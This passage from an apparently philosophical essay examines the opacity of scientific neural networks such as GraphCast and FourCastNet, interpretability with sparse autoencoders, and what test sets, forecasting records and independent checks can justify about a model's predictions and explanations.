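Boge argues that neither kind of opacity reduces to the other, because researchers can investigate each one using variables unrelated to the other. For how-opacity, he cites an experiment by Ravid Shwartz-Ziv and Naftali Tishby, who measured how much information the hidden layers carried about the input and the right answer during training. They reported that the layers first gained information about the answer and later lost information about the input. Other researchers found that this result depends heavily on the type of hidden unit. But Boge's argument relies only on the fact that the data were dots on a sphere, which could have stood for almost anything, so the experiment examined learning regardless of subject matter.

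For what-opacity, he cites physicists who simulated a hypothetical new particle and then reweighted the data so that one chosen quantity no longer helped identify the particle. In one version of the theory, removing information about mass left the network guessing at random. In another, the network still did somewhat better than chance until the physicists also removed information about the angles at which other particles flew off. The physicists learned which quantities mattered without examining the weights or following the training.

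This shows that the two questions can be studied separately, but a complete answer to one might also answer the other. A theory that could predict exactly what a network would learn from a particular dataset would answer both. Boge accepts that most methods reduce both kinds of opacity to some extent.

He also thinks what-opacity is new. Programmers of an ordinary weather simulation start from the atmosphere and write equations for wind, pressure and moisture. They may lose track of how the calculation unfolds, which is like how-opacity, but they decided what each variable stands for. GraphCast's designers decided only what the inputs and outputs stand for, and training filled in everything between them.

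I would not make this contrast too sharp, one might say on behalf of the simulators.

Humphreys quotes the physicist Steven Weinberg, who imagined a computer that followed every molecule in a glass of water. Nobody could recognize turbulence or temperature in the huge amount of tape it would produce. Climate models also accumulate kludges, which Creel describes as patches added because they work and not for any theoretical reason. So the users of a simulation may not know what accounts for its success either. Still, each molecule in Weinberg's simulation stands for something from the start, unlike a single hidden unit in GraphCast.

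In later work, Humphreys called this last problem representational opacity. In *Epistemic Control and the Normativity of Machine Learning-Based Science*, Ratti (2026) explains that it has two sources. A network's representations are implicit, so we have to infer what they refer to, often without knowing how. They are also distributed, so many units together represent one feature, and each unit helps represent many features.

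When a network distributes a concept across several units, we may not be able to read it from any one of them. Suppose one hidden unit holds a + b and another holds a − b, where a is the strength of a cyclone and b is the amount of sea ice. We can't determine the cyclone's strength from either unit alone, but half their sum is a. This combination is easy to find if we know we are looking for cyclones and have only two units to combine. Humphreys and Rafael Alvarado raised the more worrying possibility that some of a network's features match no human concept and may stay unknowable.

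### Watching the training

Stein and Raidl argue that a network is hard to understand even if we watch it form. They use the term "learning opacity" for the lack of understanding of how the weights develop during training, including broad features such as how quickly training settles down. They trace it to three properties that networks share with complex systems in nature.

One reason a network stays opaque is sensitivity to the starting point. In a simple model of population growth, xₙ₊₁ = 4xₙ(1 − xₙ), a starting value of 0.51 leads to about 0.53 after ten steps, but 0.52 leads to about 0.996. In networks, the rule for drawing the random starting weights matters most. In one experiment, a network trained successfully under one rule but failed under another that differed in a single parameter.

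The second property is feedback. Each weight's update depends on all the other weights, and changing that weight alters their next updates. The third is sensitivity to the training data. Stein and Raidl cite a case where researchers altered one training image too slightly for people to see, and the trained network's answers changed on 16 of 30 test images.

Sensitivity is a problem in weather research partly because nobody can measure the atmosphere exactly. Network researchers can record every starting weight and rerun the training, but they usually can't tell in advance, even roughly, what a change will do. Stein and Raidl conclude that full access does not remove learning opacity and that some of it may be irreducible.

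The word "may" is important here. The two-weight network y = abx from the last section has feedback, because the slope for a depends on b and the slope for b depends on a, yet we can solve the equation its training follows. Engineers can also now predict how the best step size changes with a network's width. Stein and Raidl allow for this kind of progress. They note that biologists can describe predator and prey population sizes mathematically without following each animal, and they suggest looking for a similarly coarse description of networks.

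### What a theory of averages would leave out

Simon and colleagues are looking for such a description. They say the main obstacle is complexity, not opacity, since researchers can measure everything about training but the parts interact in complicated ways. They differ from the philosophers mostly in vocabulary. Simon and colleagues use "opacity" to mean a lack of access. On Humphreys's definition, a process can be opaque even if we have access to all of it, because it is too complex for us to know what matters in it.

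A successful learning mechanics would directly reduce how-opacity. It might explain, for instance, why a certain starting rule fails. But because it would mostly predict averages, it could get GraphCast's error right without showing whether anything inside the network corresponds to a cyclone.

Simon and colleagues don't expect it to. They compare their theory to physics, and they compare mechanistic interpretability, the attempt to reverse-engineer trained networks, to biology. They also concede that nobody has found a simple description of the data, although researchers can inspect every example. This is close to Boge's point about what-opacity, because what a network learns depends on patterns in the data that nobody has described.

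### What researchers can find inside

Much recent work on scientific networks uses a tool called a sparse autoencoder. At each of 40,962 points on the globe, each processing layer of GraphCast produces a list of 512 numbers, h. The autoencoder is a second, smaller network that learns to rebuild this list from a large dictionary of patterns:

h ≈ b + z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + … + z₄₀₉₆d₄₀₉₆

Here b is a constant list, each d is a learned pattern of 512 numbers, and each z is the strength of that pattern at one point on the globe. At most 32 of the 4,096 strengths can be nonzero. Researchers call the patterns features and hope that each one will mean something, as a and b did in the two-unit example.

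MacMillan and Ouellette (2025), in *Towards mechanistic understanding in a data-driven weather model*, applied this method to the middle of GraphCast and looked for features that match tropical cyclones. They scored each feature by F1, which measures how well the places where it is active overlap with the places that have a cyclone. If the feature and the cyclones each cover 100 points and share 48, F1 is 0.48. The best feature scored 0.48, and the best single hidden unit scored 0.01.

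They then changed the strength of the cyclone feature partway through a forecast and let GraphCast finish the calculation. Strengthening the feature produced stronger storms, and weakening it produced weaker ones, in ways consistent with the physics. This is better evidence than a correlation because it shows that GraphCast uses the feature. The feature may not represent cyclones specifically, though, since strengthening a feature for rotating air might have a similar effect.

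Two other features seemed to follow the extent of Arctic and Antarctic sea ice, which is not among GraphCast's inputs. MacMillan and Ouellette suggest that GraphCast infers the ice from other data, but they found only a correlation, and many things vary with the seasons. When they repeated the analysis on a GraphCast with random weights, they also found features with daily and seasonal rhythms, so a rhythm alone doesn't show that a network has learned something. The trained network's features matched weather patterns much better, but some followed the layout of GraphCast's internal grid and were often unrelated to the weather.

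The features also depend partly on the autoencoder. Liu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Tropical Cyclone Attributes in Sparse Autoencoder Features of an AI Weather Model*, trained five autoencoders on the same layer of GraphCast, changing only the random seed. They compared the features with 205 cyclones from 2018 and 2019. The best feature's typical F1 ranged from 0.345 to 0.512 across the autoencoders. That feature was far ahead of the second-best in one autoencoder but only 0.027 ahead in another. GraphCast's weights were identical every time, so a statement like "GraphCast has a cyclone feature" is partly about the autoencoder.

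The overall organization was more stable. In all five cases, several features matched the cyclones' positions, and some of these also matched the pattern of air pressure. In the autoencoder that Liu and colleagues examined most closely, the match with position was spread over the equivalent of about 18 equally good features, the match with pressure over about 60, and the match with intensity over about 700. In GraphCast's deeper layers, the best position feature matched the cyclone's position six hours ahead better than its current position. Liu and colleagues therefore think this organization can be described more reproducibly than any single feature.

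Biologists have found many features that look meaningful. According to *Circuits, Features, and Heuristics in Molecular Transformers* (2025), features in the genome model Evo 2 line up with the boundaries between the coding and non-coding parts of genes and with places where viruses have inserted their DNA into bacteria. *Interpretable enzyme function prediction via sparse autoencoder features of ESMC* (2026) describes 16,384 features from a protein model with 6 billion weights. The language model GPT-5 labeled them all, marking 2,984 as binding sites for other molecules and 1,189 as related to catalysis.

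Researchers can label every feature without understanding every feature. *Towards Efficient Auto-Interpretability of Boltz-1 Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), which examines a model of protein structure, warns that the usual way of scoring labels confuses how clear a feature is with how well the language model writes descriptions. It also notes that sparse autoencoders tend to do worse than linear probes, the method that found forces and ellipses in the networks trained on planetary orbits. But probes find only what researchers already know to look for, while an autoencoder could in principle find something new.

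Even an accurate label may not tell us how a feature affects a model's output. In *Mechanistic Interpretability of Antibody Language Models Using SAEs*, Haque, Turnbull and colleagues (2025) found features that correlated strongly with biological concepts but did not reliably control the antibodies the model generated. Another type of autoencoder gave them better control, but its features were harder to interpret.

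Researchers can now identify parts of what some scientific networks have learned, and sometimes show that a network uses them, but they are still far from a full account. To keep GraphCast's forecast working as usual, MacMillan and Ouellette had to add back the part of its internal values that their 4,096 features failed to reproduce, so an unexplained remainder still contributes to every forecast.

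### Microscopes are opaque too

Many philosophers think opacity matters less than it seems. People used microscopes successfully without understanding the optics, and an experienced doctor may recognize a disease without being able to list the signs. We trust both because of their record. *Black Boxes in Black Hole Imaging* (Doboszewski and Elder, 2026) defends a similar view of neural networks. It draws on computational reliabilism, the position that a scientist may believe an algorithm's results if the algorithm reliably gives trustworthy ones, whether or not anyone understands its inner workings.

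The Event Horizon Telescope is a hard case for this view. It combines radio dishes around the world to make images of black holes, but its data are so sparse that very different images fit them equally well, and nobody can check the images by observing a black hole up close. Doboszewski and Elder still think that astronomers could use an opaque network to make images, provided that other methods independently check the results. Under those conditions, they see little need to understand how the network works internally.

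The errors in the cosmology software support them, because scientists found those errors by comparing the results of two packages, not by understanding either one completely.

Doboszewski and Elder don't think all opacity is harmless, though. They are more worried about the simulations of hot gas around the black hole at the center of our galaxy, because modelers don't fully understand why these succeed or fail. A network trained on them could reproduce their mistakes, and making the network transparent would not correct those mistakes.

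Ratti argues that how much opacity matters depends on the researcher's goal. Cancer biologists often want to know the parts of a mechanism and how they interact, and a large network does not provide this in a form they can use. But they also want to sort tumors into molecular types. Opacity does much less harm there, because they can compare the network's groups with clinical and laboratory measurements.

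This fits Humphreys's definition, which counts only the elements relevant to justification. But the inside of a network can still matter even when its record is good. A record covers only certain conditions, and knowing what the network relies on helps in judging whether it will stay accurate under others. If GraphCast's forecasts depended on some regularity of the past forty years that a warmer climate would remove, its past accuracy would not reveal this.

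What-opacity is also directly relevant when a scientist claims that a network works the way the phenomenon does, because the claim is partly about what the network has learned. It is irrelevant to the theorem about knots, which has its own proof.

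## Relying on the predictions of one model

A forecaster who uses a network's storm track needs the track to be right but may not care how the network produced it. The claim that a network's predictions are accurate is the weaker version of a specific-model claim. Scientists can check it without a theory of deep learning or an understanding of the network if they have enough new cases with known answers.

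### What a test set guarantees

The bounds in the section on theory are so loose because they have to cover every function that training might return. After training, only one function is left to judge. Suppose we fix its weights and test it on n new cases, drawn independently from the same source as the cases it will meet in use. Hoeffding's inequality then says that, with probability at least 1 − δ,

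true error ≤ test error + √(ln(1/δ) / 2n)

The formula does not include the number of weights, so the guarantee is the same for a network with nine weights or a trillion. If a network gets 500 of 10,000 test cases wrong, its test error is 5%. For 95% confidence we set δ = 0.05, which makes the square root about 0.012, so the true error is at most about 6.2%. A calculation tailored to low error rates gives a tighter bound of about 5.4%. With only 100 test cases, the formula's margin would be about 12 percentage points instead of 1.2.

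A storm forecast is never exactly right, but a forecaster can count it as an error if it misses by more than, say, 100 nautical miles. The formula then limits how often such misses happen, but not how large they are.

The guarantee holds only if the test cases are new to the network, come from the same source as the cases it will be used on, and were not used to choose the network. Breaking the last condition sometimes does little harm. If a team scores 1,000 finished networks on the same 10,000 cases and keeps the best one, the union bound replaces ln(1/δ) with ln(1,000/δ), and the margin grows from 1.2 to 2.2 points. But the 2.2-point margin assumes that all 1,000 networks existed before the team saw any scores. Usually people look at a score, change something and train again, and then the formula no longer applies as it stands.

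In *Reliability and Interpretability in Science and Deep Learning*, Scorzato (2024) interprets this condition very strictly. If researchers have read a paper that used certain data, those data may have influenced their design, so they should test it on other data. Few researchers could comply, because most research on deep networks relies on the same few datasets. In 2018, Benjamin Recht and colleagues tried to measure the effect of this reuse by collecting new test images for CIFAR10, following the original procedure as closely as they could. A broad range of networks lost between 4 and 10 percentage points of accuracy on the new images. Overuse of the old test set should have inflated the newest networks' scores the most, but those networks lost the least accuracy. Recht and colleagues therefore attributed the drop to small differences between the old and new images.

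### Passing the test and failing in use

Leakage happens when information about the test answers gets into training. Trevor Hastie, Robert Tibshirani and Jerome Friedman demonstrate it in their textbook *The Elements of Statistical Learning*. They generated 50 cases with 5,000 random measurements each and assigned labels unrelated to the measurements, so no method could do better than 50% error. They then selected the 100 measurements that best matched the labels across all 50 cases, and only afterward divided the cases into training and test portions. The estimated error was 3%, because the selection had already used the test answers.

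Leakage is easy to introduce by mistake in a long chain of data processing. In 2023 Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan reported that researchers had found it in 17 fields, affecting 294 papers.

A network that relies on a shortcut can score well even on a test with no leakage, because the test data contain the shortcut too. John Zech and colleagues (2018) trained networks to detect pneumonia in chest X-rays from two hospital systems. About 34% of the images from one system showed pneumonia, compared with about 1% from the other. The score was how often a network ranked a random X-ray with pneumonia above a random one without it, so guessing would score 0.5. The network scored 0.931 on new images from the same two systems and 0.815 on images from a third. Ranking the images in the first test only by hospital system would have scored 0.861, and a network could identify the system almost perfectly.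 The first test correctly estimated performance on more images from the same mixture of hospitals, but a doctor needs to know which patients within one hospital have pneumonia.

The third hospital is also a case of distribution shift, which can cause errors even without an obvious shortcut. Doboszewski and Elder describe an example from cosmology. Francisco Villaescusa-Navarro and colleagues used about a million galaxies from 2,000 simulated universes to train networks to estimate how much matter a universe contains. The networks' estimates from a single galaxy were accurate to within about 10%. But networks trained on galaxies from one simulation program, IllustrisTNG, failed on galaxies from another, SIMBA, and vice versa. Astronomers would want to apply such a network to the real universe, where it could fail for the same reason.

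The remaining problem, underspecification, is that the training data and the test score don't determine which network we get. The two solutions to the exclusive or in the first section are a small example, since they gave the same outputs on all the data but different outputs at (½, ½). Alexander D'Amour and colleagues (2020) trained 50 image-recognition networks that differed only in their random seed. Their accuracy on ordinary test images averaged about 76%, with a standard deviation of 0.1 percentage points. On pixelated versions of the images, it averaged about 20%, with a standard deviation of 2.4 points. Someone choosing among the networks by test score could not have known which ones were more accurate on pixelated images.

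### A hurricane model's record

Weather forecasting is an unusually good test of a model's predictions. Forecasters publish each forecast before the weather occurs, so the outcome cannot have leaked into the training data.

Google DeepMind forecasts hurricanes with the same model that it uses for everyday weather, which is newer than GraphCast. WPLG Local 10's *The AI hurricane model that continues to blow away the competition* (2026), by the meteorologist Michael Lowry, gives the model's results up to September 6, 2026. Across the Atlantic and the eastern and central Pacific, the model predicted storm tracks better than any other publicly available model, and it beat the US National Hurricane Center's official forecasts by as much as 30% at five days. It had already beaten them at most lead times in 2025. Google DeepMind (2026) reports that the model's three-day forecasts are as good as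 earlier models' two-day ones, which it equates with about a decade of progress.

The model did well again in October. *How AI is transforming hurricane forecasts* (Meszaros, 2026) reports that conventional models first predicted Hurricane Isaias would move toward southeastern Louisiana, while DeepMind's model predicted from the start that it would move toward the western Florida Panhandle. Isaias came ashore in the western Panhandle as a Category 2 storm.

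DeepMind's model was less impressive at forecasting storm strength, where it did about as well as the official forecast and worse than an aid that combines several models. Its forecasts can also be inconsistent from one to the next. It had the lowest track errors for Hurricane Lowell, which passed Hawaii in September, but its successive forecasts swung back and forth while the official ones shifted steadily east. James Franklin, the former Hurricane Center branch chief who compiled the results, thought the official forecast had settled on the right track sooner. An average error doesn't show how soon forecasts settle, which matters to anyone deciding whether to order an evacuation.

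A model that does one task well may do another badly. In 2025, an AI model from the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts predicted storm tracks about as well as DeepMind's model, but its forecasts of storm strength were worse than historical averages. The Centre has since added a correction that cut the error in storm strength by a factor of three when applied to the 2025 storms.

A hurricane season also contains few independent cases, because successive forecasts of one storm tend to share their errors. With 40 independent storms, the margin in our formula would be about 19 percentage points. Strictly, the forecasting record applies to only one set of weights, and the Hurricane Center is already working with Google on a successor, according to eNCA's *AI sharpens hurricane forecasts, but humans still call the shots* (2026).

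### Training without the strongest storms

Forecasters most need warning of storms so strong that the training data contains few or no storms like them. Meteorologists call a weather event a gray swan if it is physically possible but absent from the record. Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues (2025), in *Can AI weather models predict out-of-distribution gray swan tropical cyclones?*, created artificial gray swans by removing strong storms from the training data.

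The researchers trained the network FourCastNet on global weather data from 1979 to 2015. In one version, they removed every moment at which the air pressure anywhere in the tropics fell below 988 hectopascals. Lower pressure means a stronger storm, and this threshold removed roughly all storms of Category 3 and above. It also removed a quarter of the data, so they trained a comparison version that kept all the strong storms but left out a random quarter of the data. They trained each of five versions five times from different random weights and tested the resulting 25 networks on Category 5 storms from 2018 to 2023.

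| Missing from the training data | Ordinary global weather | Category 5 storms |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Good | Forecast fairly well, though somewhat too weak |
| A random quarter, with no strong storms removed | About the same | About the same |
| Strong storms everywhere in the tropics | About the same | Missed |
| Strong storms in the North Atlantic only | About the same | Some skill in the North Atlantic |
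| Strong storms in the western Pacific only | About the same | Some skill in the western Pacific |

In 2023, for example, Hurricane Lee's winds increased by 85 miles per hour in 24 hours. Sun and colleagues made 255 forecasts of Lee with each version of the model, combining its five networks with 51 slightly different starting states of the atmosphere. With the version trained on data that included strong storms, almost all the forecasts had Lee reaching Category 5, about a day late. With the version trained without them, every forecast had Lee weakening at first, and its pressure stayed above 980 hectopascals for five days, when it would have had to fall to 970 to count as Category 5 in these data. Even when a forecast began with a storm stronger than any in training, the network predicted that it would weaken toward values in the training data.

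These networks otherwise matched the full version on global weather, weaker storms and the tracks of the Category 5 storms. Tracks depend mostly on large-scale winds, which are not rare. A forecaster with only one of these networks would have seen an excellent record, and then received a confident forecast of a moderate storm when a catastrophic one was approaching.

She could not have foreseen this failure from the formula for the test error. If one forecast in 500 involves a Category 5 storm and the network gets all of those wrong, its overall error rises by only 0.2 percentage points. She could test the network on Category 5 storms alone, but Sun and colleagues had only 20 of them. Even if the network got all 20 right, its error rate on such storms could still be as high as one in seven, at 95% confidence.

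The results for single ocean basins are more encouraging. Networks trained without strong storms in the western Pacific could still learn from those in the Atlantic, and they matched the full version on 3 of the 13 western Pacific storms. A storm with no precedent in Florida may therefore be predictable if similar ones have struck the Philippines. But strong storms outside the tropics did not help, although their pressures are just as low. They get their energy differently, so their winds and pressures have a different relationship.

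### What the experiment means for newer models

The experiment does not contradict DeepMind's record. DeepMind trains its weather models on data that include Category 5 storms, and Isaias was not unprecedented. The model's success in 2026 therefore did not require the kind of extrapolation that failed in the experiment, and it does not show that the model could extrapolate in that way. Sun and colleagues expect other AI weather models to have the same weakness because they learn in similar ways, but they tested only one model. In a later summary, they explain that such experiments are uncommon because training these networks takes so much computation.

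In *Can AI Forecast the Extremes?*, Chalumeau, Renard and colleagues (2026) tested newer networks on 178 cyclones, using years outside each network's training data. For storms in 2025, they compared a DeepMind network called FGN with the European Centre's physics-based system. FGN gave a higher probability to the storm's actual positions in about 90% of the 41 storms they could compare. But its peak winds were too weak, and the physics-based system's were closer to the actual winds.

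The training data may be part of the cause. DeepMind first trained FGN on ERA5, a reconstruction of past weather that understates the winds in cyclones. It then trained FGN further on more detailed data, but the model's storms still resembled those in ERA5. Chalumeau and colleagues caution that this resemblance does not prove that ERA5 is the cause. Still, if a test set contains the same kind of error as the training set, a network scores better by reproducing it. More test data from the same source would make the score more precise but would not remove this bias.

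FGN got the relationship between wind and pressure nearly right. The rank correlation between the two was −0.88 in the more detailed data, meaning that storms with lower pressure generally had stronger winds, and −0.83 in FGN's forecasts. The network had learned something about the structure of cyclones that still applied to strong storms, even though it forecast them to be too weak.

*AI Models Still Lag Behind Traditional Numerical Models in Predicting Sudden-Turning Typhoons* (2025) reports that Pangu-Weather, a neural network, predicted the tracks of storms from 2020 to 2024 better than physics-based models overall, but did worse on rare sudden turns, like the one Typhoon Khanun made in 2023. Chalumeau and colleagues also cite a 2026 study by Zhongwei Zhang and colleagues in which physics-based models did better than neural networks on record-breaking weather. The evidence therefore supports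 relying on the best networks for most storm tracks, but gives much less support to relying on them alone for the strength of an exceptional storm.

### Can a good record justify belief?

Computational reliabilism is the view that scientists can be justified in trusting an opaque model's predictions if the model gives trustworthy results most of the time. Juan Durán and Nico Formanek developed it for computer simulations from an older theory that a belief is justified if a reliable process produced it. Durán and Karin Jongsma later applied the view to AI. As evidence that an algorithm is reliable, Durán and Formanek would look at technical tests of the program, whether its results survive changes in the assumptions, its history of successes and failures, and expert judgment.

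The difficulty is deciding which cases "most of the time" refers to. FourCastNet trained without the strong storms is reliable if we count all weather, and unreliable if we count only Category 5 hurricanes. A forecast of Hurricane Lee belongs to both groups. Philosophers call this the generality problem, and it affects any theory that bases justification on reliability. The model's record is therefore useful to a forecaster only if she knows which past cases resemble the present one in the ways that affect the network's predictions.

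In *Instruments, agents, and artificial intelligence*, Duede (2022) agrees that scientists can be justified in relying on neural networks, but argues that none of the familiar justifications explains why.

Duede first considers track records. The record of deep learning in general is no use, because nobody knows how many attempts have failed, and even a full count would be weak evidence about a particular network. That network's score on new data is more relevant, but Duede thinks it is still not enough. Extreme cases are common in many kinds of real data, and a test set may miss important ones. Because of underspecification, networks with equal scores may also behave differently in use.

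Both points are right, but they don't undermine the guarantee for a single network. That guarantee concerns the rate of errors, and it holds however extreme the data are, provided that future cases come from the same source. Extreme cases do make it hard to estimate the average size of the errors, since one enormous error can outweigh thousands of small ones. Underspecification causes problems when the data change. So a good test score justifies a belief about how often the network will be wrong on cases from the same source, which is narrower than the belief scientists often want.

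Duede considers the comparison between neural networks and instruments. Galileo could rely on a telescope without understanding optics because a physical process connected the image to the sky. In a Geiger counter, radiation causes the electric charge that the device detects. A trained network, however, is a mathematical function, and no physical law connects its output to the thing it predicts. A computer simulation also lacks this connection, but people build it on principles they can state and defend, whereas nobody can state the principles behind a large network's predictions.

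Mercury in a thermometer keeps the same relation to temperature, while a network's predictions depend on a pattern in past data that may not continue. This difference remains even though a network repeats its calculation as reliably as mercury expands. The pneumonia network did the same calculation in the third hospital, but the relation between an image's source and the disease no longer helped its predictions. Duede's distinction is therefore real, although some patterns in nature are stable enough that it matters little in practice.

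Finally, relying on a network can be compared with relying on an expert. A physicist can believe a theorem on a mathematician's word without being able to follow the proof. Duede thinks this is reasonable only because somebody can check the proof. The chain of trust has to end with a person who has the evidence. Even if a network has reasons for its outputs, nobody can examine them the way a mathematician can check a proof.

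Duede suggests that the justification may come from studying networks the way scientists study nature, through observation and experiment, though he thinks current techniques are immature. Sun and colleagues' work is a good example of this approach. By removing the strong storms from FourCastNet's training data, they learned something about the model that they could not have learned from its ordinary forecasts.

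Scorzato is more demanding. He argues that every estimate of error rests on assumptions that data cannot fully justify, and points out that Newton's laws passed tests for over two centuries before anyone found where they fail. Deep networks rest on such complicated assumptions that, in his view, nobody can plausibly assess the networks' reliability from statistics alone. For that, the networks would also have to be interpretable. He makes an exception for uses in which people can check the results independently.

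### Four conditions for trusting an opaque method

Doboszewski and Elder spell out their case for independent checks in four conditions:

- The training data should cover a wide range of physically reasonable possibilities.
- Users should keep track of biases that their choices may introduce.
- The method should pass tests in a domain that scientists have already explored by other means.
- Its results should agree with those of independent methods.

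They consider the first two necessary in every case. The first three are enough for more work in a familiar domain. In a new domain, where nobody has reliable answers to test against, the method must meet the fourth.

One example is a search for asteroids, which leave streaks on images from the Hubble Space Telescope. First, 11,482 volunteers identified 1,488 streaks, which the researchers used to train a network. The search of the archive produced 2,487 candidates. Scientists examined these and confirmed 1,701, of which 670 matched known objects. Nearly a third of the candidates failed the check, but this did no harm because people had looked at them before drawing conclusions. Astronomers already knew what asteroid streaks look like, so there was little doubt about what connects the model to its subject (link uncertainty).

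Examining the candidates doesn't reveal how many streaks the search missed. Scorzato notes that a method's reliability becomes important again when someone needs to know this, as an astronomer would when estimating the total number of asteroids. Researchers can also test for this without examining the network's inner workings, by using another test set of images that people have carefully searched for every streak.

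Hurricane forecasting satisfies the third condition well, at least for ordinary storms, because forecasters find out within days whether a prediction was right. They also compare several models. Dan Brown of the Hurricane Center told AFP that individual models can change their forecasts wildly from one run to the next, so specialists decide which ones suit a particular storm and blend them. They also use live measurements from aircraft and satellites. If a network missed a storm as badly as FourCastNet missed Lee, a conflicting forecast or a pressure reading from an aircraft could reveal the mistake.

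Agreement between methods is weaker evidence when they share a source of error. AI weather models learn from reconstructions of past weather like ERA5, which combine observations with a physics-based model, so they may agree with physics-based forecasts partly because they have picked up the same errors.

Doboszewski and Elder see a more serious version of this problem in black hole imaging. A machine-learning method called PRIMO produced an image of the black hole in the galaxy M87 that is about twice as sharp as the Event Horizon Telescope's original. PRIMO is not a deep network, but a deep network would raise the same problem. PRIMO learned from 30,720 simulated snapshots which fine details usually go with which coarse ones. The simulations assumed a mass for the black hole that came partly from the original image, so the agreement between the two images is not fully independent evidence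 that PRIMO's is accurate. No other method can check the extra detail. Doboszewski and Elder conclude that scientists should not rely on that detail, although it could suggest what to look for with a better telescope.

Their conditions are convincing for familiar domains, and they show why demanding interpretability is often unnecessary. But it can be hard to tell whether a domain is familiar. A Category 5 hurricane was a new domain for the version of FourCastNet trained without strong storms, even though its training data included the same ocean, the same variables and many weaker hurricanes.

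### Which failures opacity hides

Leakage has little to do with opacity. The classifier in Hastie, Tibshirani and Friedman's demonstration gave each case the label of the most similar training case. Anyone could follow how it worked, but its score was still worthless. An auditor finds leakage by tracing how the data were handled.

People can also notice many distribution shifts without looking inside the network. A hospital knows when it has bought a new scanner, and a forecaster can see that a storm's pressure is lower than any in the training data. But opacity hides whether the change matters for this particular network. In the cosmology example, the two simulation programs differ in many ways, and Doboszewski and Elder point out that nobody can easily tell which difference made the networks fail, because nobody knows what the networks learned.

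Shortcuts are harder to find in an opaque network. If doctors could read the pneumonia network as easily as the nine-constant one, they could see whether it was using the source of the image. Because they can't, they need images from another hospital or a good guess about what the shortcut might be. Opacity also makes underspecification worse. When 50 networks have the same test score and an engineer can't tell them apart by looking inside, the engineer has to use stress tests, which catch only the weaknesses that somebody thought to test for.

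A network's confidence is a poor guide to whether its prediction is right. Scorzato notes that the usual confidence scores tend to become more overconfident as inputs move further from the training data. Training several copies and checking whether they agree can reveal some underspecification, but it doesn't help when all the copies share a gap in their training data. For example, all five FourCastNets trained without strong storms erred in the same direction in their forecasts of Hurricane Lee.

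Checking a network's outputs against known physics may not show whether its predictions are reliable either. In a real cyclone, the pressure pushing air toward the center nearly balances the forces pushing it outward. Sun and colleagues found that the networks trained without strong storms produced forecasts that violated this balance within about 200 kilometers of the center, but so did the networks trained on all the data, which predicted the storms fairly well.

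## Drawing an explanation of the phenomenon from one model

A forecaster can rely on a good network without learning anything about hurricanes. Scientists usually also want to know why storms strengthen, or why one patient gets a disease and another doesn't, and some hope to find out from the networks that predict such things well. Learning this from a network requires the stronger kind of specific-model claim, that the network works the way the phenomenon does. Accuracy on a test set cannot establish that claim, because it only measures how well the network's outputs match the recorded outcomes.

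In *Understanding from Machine Learning Models*, the philosopher Emily Sullivan argues that the main obstacle to explaining a phenomenon with an opaque model is a lack of evidence connecting the model to the world, rather than our ignorance of the model itself.

### Coins on a checkerboard

Sullivan begins with a calculation whose details don't matter. A program can compute the factorial 4! = 4 × 3 × 2 × 1 by keeping a running product, or by reducing the problem to a smaller one (4! is 4 × 3!, which is 4 × 3 × 2!, and so on). If a climate model uses factorials, a scientist can use the model to explain the climate without knowing which method computes them.

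Her main example is the economist Thomas Schelling's model of segregation. Two kinds of coins sit on a checkerboard with some empty squares. If more than 70% of a coin's neighbors are of the other kind, it moves to the nearest empty square, and this repeats until no coin has to move. The board ends up segregated even though each coin would have stayed put with a majority of the other kind around it, and a reader can see this point without following the individual coins.

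Schelling's model gives a how-possibly explanation by showing that mild individual preferences could segregate a city even without institutional racism. To make this a how-actually explanation, researchers need evidence that people in real cities move for such reasons. Sullivan calls the lack of such evidence link uncertainty. Researchers found limited evidence in the early 1990s, about twenty years after Schelling published the model. This let them explain more with the model, although they had learned nothing new about how it worked.

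Sullivan thinks the same is true of neural networks, within limits. If we knew only that Schelling's program turned mixed boards into segregated ones, we couldn't use it to explain anything. But people who use a network know more than its inputs and outputs. They know how they trained and tested it, and they can make saliency maps, which highlight the parts of an image that most affect the network's answer. Such a map might show that a network tells wolves from dogs by the snow in the background.

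She then compares three networks that she considers equally opaque:

- One network identifies skin cancer from photographs. Doctors already know a lot about how the appearance of a mole relates to cancer, so link uncertainty is low, and the network can help explain why a particular mole needs a biopsy.
- Deep Patient, trained on the records of about 700,000 hospital patients, predicts 78 diseases. It did surprisingly badly on uncomplicated diabetes. Its developers suspected that this was because doctors test for diabetes at routine check-ups, so having had the test says little about who is ill. This suggests that the network relied partly on doctors' decisions to order tests, and here link uncertainty is higher.
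- The third network guesses sexual orientation from dating-site photographs. Given five photographs each of a gay man and a straight man, it could tell which was which 91% of the time. Its developers took this as support for a theory about hormones before birth. But the network also picked up on grooming and on the conventions of profile pictures, which have nothing to do with prenatal hormones. Link uncertainty is very high.

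Since the three networks are equally opaque but differ in how much we can explain with them, Sullivan concludes that link uncertainty accounts for the difference. Tim Räz and Claus Beisbart reply that the comparison shows only that link uncertainty matters. It can't show that opacity is harmless, because opacity is the same in all three cases.

### Right answers for the wrong reasons

Räz and Beisbart also make three more direct objections. One is that a network is unlike a program that computes factorials. The climate scientist knows exactly which function that program computes, but not how. Nobody knows the function that correctly sorts images of handwritten digits that well. Even if every pixel is either black or white, there are 2^784 possible images of 28 by 28 pixels, or about 10^236, and people have labeled only some tens of thousands. We have the function that the trained network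 computes, but in a form too complicated to reason with. Schelling, by contrast, chose the rules of his model and could state them in a sentence.

They also doubt that saliency maps are informative enough. A typical map shows the slope of the network's output with respect to each pixel, so it describes how the network responds to small changes in one image. The map for a similar-looking image may be quite different. Julius Adebayo and colleagues scrambled networks' weights and found that some popular methods still produced much the same map, so a convincing map may be weak evidence of what the network has learned.

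Räz and Beisbart's main objection starts from the missing theory. Understanding why something happens requires something close to a how-actually explanation, and accurate predictions or useful hints are not enough. Deep Patient may not even offer a how-possibly explanation of disease, because it shows that illness can be predicted from medical records without identifying a possible cause of anyone's illness. Nobody fully knows why networks generalize, as the experiments with random labels made clear. Räz and Beisbart therefore argue that some networks probably predict well for the wrong reasons, and that such networks do not contain the how-actually explanation the scientist wants.

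Rich Caruana and colleagues studied models for deciding which pneumonia patients to admit to hospital. In the data, patients with asthma died less often than others, because hospitals gave them more intensive care. A model trained on these data can learn to rate asthma patients as low-risk. Most of its predictions will be good, but a hospital that used it to send asthma patients home could kill some of them.

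### What a better bound would leave open

Räz and Beisbart suggest that a better theory would help. They say that if theorists could prove an upper limit on a network's worst-case error, the network would probably not be relying on spurious correlations, at least for the most part.

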